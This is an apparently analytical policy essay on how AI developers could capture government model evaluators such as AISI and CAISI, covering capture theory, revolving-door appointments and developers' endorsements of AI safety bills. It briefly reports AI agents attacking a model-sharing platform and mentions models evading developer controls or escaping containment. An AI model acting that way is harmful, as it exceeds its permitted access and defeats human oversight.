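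In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission supervising the industry would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, say capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Under this demanding definition, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, and show that the agency kept departing from it and that the industry intended and caused this.

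Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, regulation does the public more harm than good, while under weak capture it does less good than it could. Moss and Carpenter think most regulatory systems are weakly captured and suspect strong capture is far less common. An evaluation body that toned down a few passages to please a developer would be weakly captured but still worth having. If it repeatedly hid serious dangers, it could be worse than having no evaluator, because hospitals and banks might relax their precautions.

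The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to specify. Writing in ProMarket, an online economics publication, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the standard, so that capture means turning policy away from what the legislature intended. AISI and CAISI have no such standard, because ministers and officials wrote their mandates and can rewrite them. A statute would at least give critics a fixed purpose by which to judge the body's conduct.

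### Why an evaluator might keep quiet

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want. In his account, the state's great asset is its power to compel people, and companies try to use that power for themselves. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products or fixed prices. In return they offer political parties votes and money. Most voters lose too little from any one favour to bother finding out about it, so the companies meet little resistance.

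Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states had set by the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. As he expected, the limits were tighter in states where the average rail journey was short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. He admitted that his evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. Fifty years later, a reassessment in ProMarket praised the article's contributions but said Stigler "overclaims" in presenting industry control as the general rule.

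AISI can offer companies few of the benefits that Stigler thought industries seek from regulators, since it cannot fix prices or keep competitors out. That could change if models had to pass its tests before release, because large developers could afford expensive tests more easily than small ones. For now, an evaluator can probably help a developer most by not disclosing problems it finds in the developer's models.

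*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) explains when an agency has a reason to stay silent. In the model, a firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress does not, and may overpay a low-cost firm that pretends to have high costs. An agency investigates and sometimes discovers the truth. It can then tell Congress or say that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

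A low-cost firm gains from the agency's silence and would pay for it, while a high-cost firm has nothing to hide. Suppose that silence is worth *G* to the low-cost firm, and that Congress gives the agency an extra reward *R* for reporting the truth. Suppose also that it costs the firm 1 + *c* to give the agency a benefit worth 1, because favours are inefficient and bribes are risky. The firm cannot profitably buy the agency's silence if:

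(1 + *c*) × *R* ≥ *G*

For instance, if the agency's silence is worth 10 to the firm and *c* is 1, the reward for honesty has to be at least 5. In the model, Congress pays the agency for honest reports and also changes the firm's contract so that it gains less from silence. The contract change makes the firm less efficient, so the threat of collusion does harm even if no collusion takes place.

Besides bribes, Laffont and Tirole mention other ways a firm can influence an agency. Officials may hope for a job with the firm or have personal friendships with people there, and politicians whom the firm supports may put pressure on the agency. A firm can also reward an agency by not criticising it in public.

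The theory fits evaluation well if the hidden fact is how dangerous a model is, rather than a firm's costs. A developer gains from the evaluator's silence if its model is dangerous, but would like the results published if the model is safe. The evaluator could also hide a dangerous finding easily. Testers often miss abilities that a model has, so a dishonest report that they found nothing looks just like an honest one.

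In both theories, officials knowingly give something up in exchange for a benefit. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, instead describes officials who sincerely come to see the world as the industry does. People are more easily persuaded by members of their own group, people of high status and people they know socially. In one experiment Kwak cites, researchers gave some players "star" status, effectively at random, after a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

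Kwak also describes how staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the institution's existing regulator.

AISI's staff may be open to similar influence, because many of them have worked in the industry and some deal with developers' staff every day during an evaluation. But Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Worry about AI probably draws many people to AISI in the same way. Some developers' employees share that worry, though, so a tester might place more trust than the evidence justifies in a company that seems to care about safety.

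That is speculation, and Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that culture decided a regulatory outcome. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, proposes 33 behavioural indicators meant to make the idea easier to test.

### What experts said about AI policy in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry was influencing American AI policy. The 17 interviews, one of them with a group, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

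They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, asked what was missing, and then asked which ones mattered most. Two researchers independently classified the answers. The table lists the most common answers.

| How companies influence policy | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
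| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The technical or social status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Despite these concerns, most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared it would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. No interviewee thought companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of government bodies.

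The counts measure how many experts considered a method important, not how well it worked, and the sample was small and not random. The study also dates from an early period, when AISI was a few months old and the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

Later writers disagree about how exposed AI policy is to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make capture more likely. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) holds governments responsible as well as companies. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It adds that many other groups whose interests AI threatens, such as lawyers,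 teachers and media companies, could try to sway a central regulator.

### Fear of losing the next model

For an evaluation body, the risk of losing access to future models can outweigh the value of a critical report, even if the developer never threatens to withdraw access. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a critical report is worth 4 units to the institute, and that access to each of the developer's next four models is worth 3. If publishing the report creates a 0.5 probability of losing access to each model, the expected loss is 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6. This exceeds the report's value, so the institute is better off staying silent. If a legal right to access cuts the probability to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and the institute is better off publishing. It would be indifferent at a probability of one in three.

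A legal right might not protect everything the institute now receives. Suppose the law guarantees only a basic version of each model, worth 1 of the 3 units. The other 2 come from voluntary help, such as a version without safeguards and conversations with the developer's engineers. If the institute still has a 0.1 probability of losing the basic version and a 0.5 probability of losing the help, the expected loss is 4 × (0.1 + 1.0) = 4.4. The institute again does better by staying silent, even though it has a right of access. A statute would therefore have to specify what kind of access it guarantees.

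The sums leave out the damage that silence can do to reputations. If a flaw came to light later, people would ask why the institute had missed or hidden it. A developer that withheld a model would also attract criticism, as Anthropic did in September 2026. These risks may help explain why AISI has kept publishing embarrassing findings without any legal right.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 is only weak evidence that developers punish criticism in this way. There is also no documented case of AISI softening a report to keep its access.

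### What developers reveal and what evaluators publish

Even an evaluator with access to a model depends on the developer for information about how the company trained it and how its safeguards work. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts said that companies were using this information advantage. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that companies publicise examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

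A former congressional staffer told researchers that companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to debating military strategy with the military, which knows far more of the statistics and can produce new ones. A developer could dispute a bad test result the same way, by citing facts about its training or safeguards that the testers cannot check.

Expertise helps an evaluator resist capture, but it is expensive. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. If officials rely on companies to explain the technology, companies can shape what they believe. AISI, with its large technical staff, is in a better position than most public bodies. But if a developer withheld a document, AISI could still miss a danger and might never find out.

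Developers also have some influence over what evaluators publish. A report that describes an unfixed jailbreak could help attackers, so it is reasonable to let a company check a draft and ask evaluators to withhold such details. But the company could also use this review to argue for milder wording or to delay publication until after a launch.

The public record, including the dispute over Fable 5, contains clearer evidence of secrecy than of interference. A company may already have used a private review to weaken a government finding, but nobody has documented a case. Publishing the rules for such reviews would let outsiders see whether a company can do more than correct errors, without revealing any trade secrets.

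### Moving between government and developers

Staff who move between an agency and the companies it oversees bring knowledge that an AI evaluator could hardly do without. But officials who hope for a job with a company may treat it leniently. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career.

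*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models an agency whose experts serve only briefly and can sometimes hide the evidence they collect. The agency has to deter its experts from helping the firm it regulates, while also considering the careers they could have elsewhere. The same problem could arise with AI testers, whose skills are very valuable to the companies whose models they test.

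Moves from government to industry can become common, as they have in finance. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. In Wei and colleagues' study, some experts did not yet consider this revolving door a major problem in AI, while others expected it to grow once governments began to regulate. In the best-known British cases, a former prime minister and a former government adviser went to Anthropic.

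Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed the jobs that former ministers wanted to take, found no sign that the post was a reward for anything he had done in office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive at a roundtable in May 2023 but had held no one-to-one meetings with the company. The Cabinet Office said that he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic.

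ACOBA nevertheless saw a reasonable concern that the appointment would seem to give Anthropic unfair access and influence, particularly during a debate about how to regulate AI. It set these conditions:

- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office. This condition has no end date.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on government bids and contracts.
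- For the same two years, he may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this does not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Sunak replied that the role was internal, like working in a think tank, and that he would not advise on specific British policies. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep him away from lobbying and to have other senior staff deal with the government.

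The two years ran from July 2024, when Sunak left office. ACOBA gave its advice about 14 months later, so the temporary conditions applied for only about ten more months. They had expired by September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. There is no evidence that Sunak had any part in that decision, but the timing shows how soon such restrictions can expire. A separate parliamentary rule bans paid lobbying by MPs.

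Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and had advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September 2026, it became public that Anthropic had appointed him managing director of international affairs, a job that covers the company's relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research.

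Officials had known about Clifford's job at Anthropic since 31 July and had approved the arrangement, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stay out of ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to help the company. Two days after the announcement, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the new post "a global lobbying role" and its combination with his ARIA role "a clear conflict of interest". Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would have to compete against someone meant to champion them.

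Clifford decided to leave ARIA on 6 September, saying his new job should not distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him to resign. McDonald allowed Clifford to stay until 6 November under stricter conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest.

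The two cases show that a developer can hire people who know how the British government makes AI policy, and that officials may approve an overlap that Parliament finds unacceptable. Neither case involves a tester who examined a company's model and then went to work for that company, and Clifford's conflict of interest concerned a research funder, not AISI. It is unknown whether the prospect of a job with a developer has affected anyone's work at AISI.

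### Writing the tests and selling to the government

Developers know their models best, so evaluators should consult them when designing tests. Some of this help is documented, such as the developers' workshops on the EU's code of practice and the Frontier Model Forum's account of testing practice.

Companies may favour tests on which their models do well. An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the goal of AI ethics, although it addresses hardly any of the harm. An expert at a European think tank described attempts to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

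A developer might influence an evaluation body more quietly, for instance by persuading it that a difficult test is unrealistic. No public evidence shows that this has happened at AISI. An evaluator with its own private tests is harder to influence this way than one that relies on methods the industry already uses.

Developers also want governments as customers and partners. In February 2025, the UK government announced AISI's new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government said it wanted further agreements with leading AI companies to increase productivity and growth.

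The agreement with Anthropic is not legally binding. According to ACOBA, the two sides would explore how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could improve public services and how the company's tools could support British start-ups. The agreement also covers Anthropic's work with AISI on evaluating capabilities and security risks. The government was therefore discussing possible uses of a company's product while its institute was testing it for dangers.

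Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to AISI's name change by warning against superficial checks that would approve AI systems for defence before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The concern is reasonable, because a minister who has promised that Claude will improve public services may not welcome a report that makes it look unsafe. But the agreement proves only that the government has two interests in the same company.

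### Capture by the government of the day

Elected ministers are entitled to set a public body's priorities, but they could also misuse an evaluation body for their own ends, for example by withholding a finding that would embarrass them or by singling out a company they dislike. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if an industry brought it about.

Ministers can easily change what an evaluator studies. They ruled out a politically sensitive subject for AISI without having to ask Parliament. The press release about AISI's new name said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the founding paper had listed biased output among the harms to study. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that AISI's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. AISI did continue some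 research on social effects.

The American government has put more pressure on evaluation by asking developers to delay AISI's access and by keeping its own review framework secret. Its relations with individual companies also give it reasons to care about the results. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls when it appointed its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. Officials might welcome a bad test result for a developer they are in conflict with, or a good one for a developer they rely on.

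There is no evidence that CAISI has altered a result for either reason. If its researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic says, they kept some independence from an administration in open dispute with the company. Their opinion would have been more useful to the public if CAISI had published it.

Laffont and Tirole show why pressure from ministers and pressure from companies may add up rather than cancel out. In one version of their model, environmentalists want a polluting firm to produce less. If Congress does not know the firm's true costs, it settles for a contract under which the firm sometimes produces less. The firm and the environmentalists therefore both gain when the agency hides what it knows about those costs, and the firm earns more as the environmentalists become more powerful.

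This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. AISI and CAISI are in a similar position, since neither can block a model. A government that has built its growth plans around a developer's products may, like the developer, want a mild report. In that case, giving ministers more control over the evaluator would make the problem worse.

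## What does it mean when AI developers endorse such a body or bill?

Companies can influence an evaluation body before it exists, by supporting, opposing or rewriting the law that would create it. Since 2024 leading American developers have endorsed several laws on frontier AI, often after asking for changes. An endorsement makes a bill easier to pass and suggests that the industry can accept it, but it can also mean that the bill requires very little of the industry.

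### California's Frontier Model Division

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener took through the California legislature in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have drawn up safety plans before training a model and assessed its risks before releasing it, and outside auditors would have checked their work. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reviewed developers' annual certification reports. The Division would have been closer to a small regulator than to an evaluation body, because it would mainly have handled developers' documents rather than tested their models.

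On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill, but would if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. It agreed that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it wanted each company to decide what its safety plan contained, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The bill instead let the state sue over a poor plan before anyone was harmed. Anthropic said the science was too young for such lawsuits. Its own leaders had spent months on a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities.

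Anthropic argued that the state did not need the Division if it was not going to judge the plans. The company also objected that the Division would have a vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and that it might harm start-ups, depending on its "opinions or political agenda".

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for a campaign group that sponsored the bill.

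| Subject | Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with three duties moved to an existing state agency |
| Penalties before any harm | Only for a missing, ignored or misdescribed safety plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Safety plans | Companies choose the content and publish a version | Companies publish them and must take "reasonable care" |
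| Auditors | Not mentioned | State rules for auditors become binding |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 15 days instead of 72 hours | No change |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove | Kept |
| Uniform prices for computing power | Remove | Removed |

The three duties that survived were revising the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. A board, which the amendments enlarged from five members to nine, would oversee the agency that took on these duties.

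Others besides Anthropic influenced these changes. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributed them to proposals from "Anthropic and others", and Calvin wrote that Wiener dropped the Division because several stakeholders worried about institutional overhead. Still, Anthropic's letter specifically asked for the Division's removal.

Six days after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and worried that the rules for auditors could distract them from safety. Google and Meta disapproved of the bill and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz loudly opposed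 it, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which did not bring back the Division.

### The 2024 letter to Congress

In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent by the end of the year. The institute, which later became CAISI, tested models only when their developers agreed, and making it permanent would not have given it any power over the companies.

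Their support is therefore weak evidence of how much oversight they would accept. The request was still sensible. Congress did not act on it, and eight months later the Commerce Secretary renamed and redirected the institute without a vote.

### State laws and OpenAI's federal plan

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would make law of practices that it and many other leading developers already followed, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting on new models. Anthropic therefore had to change little, but the law stopped companies from dropping these practices when they became inconvenient and exposed them to fines for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks.

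Illinois went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which added outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, while the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. The bill passed the state House unanimously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* presented the two endorsements as a sign that developers did not expect the law to be onerous.

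In early June OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the plan provision by provision. OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks, an approach it called "reverse federalism". It also wanted a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier models before release, with developers required to take part.

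OpenAI's proposal would make government testing mandatory, while the three texts in Congress that would establish CAISI all leave it voluntary. But CAISI could not block a model's release under the proposal, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The testing requirement would therefore mean little unless Congress also gave CAISI enough money and staff to finish on time.

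Khan's main worry is that Congress can displace state laws on the day it passes an act, whereas CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is permanently open to influence from the most technically capable party, and recommends public consultation and published reasons for each change. Congress could also delay preempting state laws until the new tests were ready.

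Two months later, OpenAI and Google opposed a stricter state bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The bill, which the Massachusetts Senate had passed, would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic and two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, supported it. OpenAI suggested annual audits on the Illinois model instead and warned legislators against "fragmented oversight".

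OpenAI used a law it had endorsed to argue against a stricter one. Its support for the Illinois law may still be sincere, since one annual audit recognised everywhere would be cheaper and simpler than several different ones. But a company can also support a moderate law partly because it expects to need an alternative to a stricter one.

Anthropic's position in Massachusetts is better evidence that it will accept a burden, because it would have had to pay for evaluations three times a year. It may also have expected to handle the evaluations more easily than OpenAI, whose agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

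### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic published a federal framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares the proposed testing system to the Federal Aviation Administration's, since the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public, and Congress was negotiating over preemption largely without it.

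On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker than the June framework in several ways.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

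Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who wrote the summary of the SB 1047 amendments, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

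Developers would need outside evaluators to check their models and practices. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The House's FRONTIER Act would at least require them to have a licence.

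The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make court orders harder to obtain. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

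Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on protecting models from theft, and it addressed models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law. He said the damage thresholds came from California's existing laws, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

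Cimino argued that the power to block models is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers intact. That appears to conflict with the ban on other agencies suspending a model, and the rewritten text would need to resolve this.

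Mowshowitz rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency orders over chemical or workplace hazards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that even workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the company. For frontier AI, he would go further and let the government take a model down before any argument in court. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, the department would struggle to build the detailed case that the court required.

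The government's order against Fable 5 in June gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved. But protecting companies from arbitrary orders does not require self-certified evaluators or a court that can consider only one kind of harm.

On 7 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had not read the draft legislative text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The draft may therefore be poor evidence of what Amodei himself wants, but congressional offices received it as Anthropic's proposal.

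### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a well-known answer in 1983, when he suggested that many lasting regulations have both moral and self-interested supporters. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave the law a respectable public argument, and the bootleggers gave politicians other reasons to support it.

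In AI, safety groups are the obvious Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, and large developers are the possible bootleggers, who would profit from it. A law that both support may still be good, since the safety groups may be right about the harm. A developer can also fit both roles if it fears its own technology and hopes to profit from the rules.

A developer could profit from such a bill if it raises rivals' costs. A hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost Anthropic about 0.01% of its annualized revenue, which Transformer put at more than $47 billion in May 2026. It would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1%. Most of the bills exempt companies smaller than that, so they protect young start-ups but could discourage companies that are about to join the leading developers. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth at that point, and says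 the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

A rule can also raise large rivals' costs. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic complained that some companies had not adopted safety plans and that others were vague about theirs. A law requiring such plans costs careful companies little and careless ones more, which gives careful companies an advantage that the public may want them to have.

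Companies may also support one law to avoid another. A single federal law could replace stricter state laws, or give Congress a reason to stop work on a stronger bill. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", as Gold reported. That could be good advice on a problem that is getting worse quickly, but it would also suit a company that wants a moderate law before support grows for a harsh one.

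Some executives may also sincerely believe what they say about the danger, and competition can give them a reason to support regulation. A developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers to one that does not. If the law requires every developer to spend that month, the careful one can do so without falling behind.

Anthropic's draft suggests another motive, protection from the government. A company that has had to withdraw a product overnight may want a statute mainly because it limits what officials can do.

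Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company supports a bill sincerely or out of self-interest. They often don't need to, because either motive can produce a bill that protects people or a bad one.

### What an endorsement is worth as evidence

A company's endorsement is useful evidence about a bill if the company treats protective and weak bills differently. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

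Suppose that, of 100 bills, 50 are protective, meaning that they would noticeably reduce the danger, and 50 are weak. A company endorses 20 of the protective bills (40%) and 40 of the weak ones (80%). Of the 60 bills it endorses, 20 are protective, so its endorsement lowers the probability that a bill is protective from one half to one third.

Another company also endorses 40% of protective bills but only 20% of weak ones. It endorses 20 protective bills and 10 weak ones, so its endorsement raises the probability to two thirds. In general:

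odds after the endorsement = odds before × (share of protective bills endorsed ÷ share of weak bills endorsed)

The first company endorses 40% of protective bills and 80% of weak ones, so its endorsement halves the odds that a bill is protective. The second endorses 40% of protective bills and 20% of weak ones, so its endorsement doubles those odds. If a company endorses both kinds equally often, its endorsement gives no information about which kind a bill is. Of the 40 bills the first company doesn't endorse, 30 are protective, so a bill without its support has a 75% chance of being protective.

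The same calculation can include a rival's reaction. Suppose the first company endorses a bill and a rival objects to it. If the rival objects to 90% of protective bills and 30% of weak ones, its objection triples the odds that the bill is protective, from 1:2 to 3:2, and raises the probability from one third to 60%. This assumes that each company judges the bill for itself. An objection from a group that opposes every bill would not change the odds.

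Nobody knows the real percentages, because developers have taken public positions on too few bills to estimate them, and a company's habits can change with its circumstances, as Anthropic's may have done after June 2026. The example also assumes that the bill is fixed, but a company can ask for amendments first and endorse the bill once it is weaker.

### Testing an endorsement against the text

Examining the particular bill is more reliable than guessing at a company's habits. A reader can compare the drafts from before and after the company commented, and identify what the company gave up, meaning anything the law would make it do that it does not already do or would rather avoid. The reader can then check which rivals object, and whether they object to everything.

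For SB 1047, the comparison is mixed. The state lost the Frontier Model Division and much of its power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. But the rules for auditors became binding, and developers had to publish plans and audit reports that they would previously have sent only to the Division.

Anthropic made a modest concession. It had asked for a bill under which the state would not judge safety plans, but came close to endorsing one that required audits and allowed court orders before any harm occurred. However, it expected the compliance burden to be "feasible" for companies like itself, and it already had the kind of safety plan the bill required.

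The objections from Google and Meta suggest that the amended bill still had some force. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is weaker evidence, since a group it backs also opposed the milder Illinois law.

The amended bill was probably still protective on balance, and Anthropic's lukewarm support was modest evidence in its favour. But the changes were a loss for anyone who mainly wanted a public body with its own expertise, because an existing agency would have taken on the most important duties alongside its other work. A developer's endorsement can therefore offer some reassurance about a bill as a whole while giving a misleading impression of the public body in it.

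The October 2026 draft does worse. Anthropic wrote it, so the best comparison is with Anthropic's June framework. The framework gave the government the power to block a model that failed a test, while the draft only lets it ask a court to do so, under strict conditions. In the framework, Anthropic also promised to leave state laws alone unless Congress matched its proposal, but the draft would preempt them in exchange for something weaker than that proposal.

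The draft is also in tension with the company's earlier views. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Its draft, circulated about two years later, would not give the Commerce Department power to write such rules at any point.

Anthropic would have taken on some real duties under the draft, including outside evaluation and stronger security. In return, it would have escaped several state laws and gained strong protection against orders to withdraw a model. The loudest objections came from safety advocates rather than rival developers, including Encode, which had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts six weeks earlier.

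Cimino offered a partial defence, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law unless it limits state or federal regulation. A weak bill may therefore be the strongest one that can pass. Mowshowitz answered that a company's opening draft anchors the negotiation and shows which compromises the company would accept. A company that wants a strong law has little reason to make concessions before anyone asks for them.

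The same developer supported a demanding bill in Massachusetts and proposed a weak federal draft within two months of each other, so a company's reputation on safety is a poor substitute for reading the text of a bill it endorses.

Outsiders can apply this test only if they can see the drafts. Gold reported that in September 2026 developers and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff their views on an unpublished bill that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. A legislature could publish companies' comments along with each version of a bill, as happened in effect with Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047. Anthropic's federal draft, by contrast, became public only because of a leak.

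### Spending on elections

Companies and their executives also spend money to influence who writes these laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

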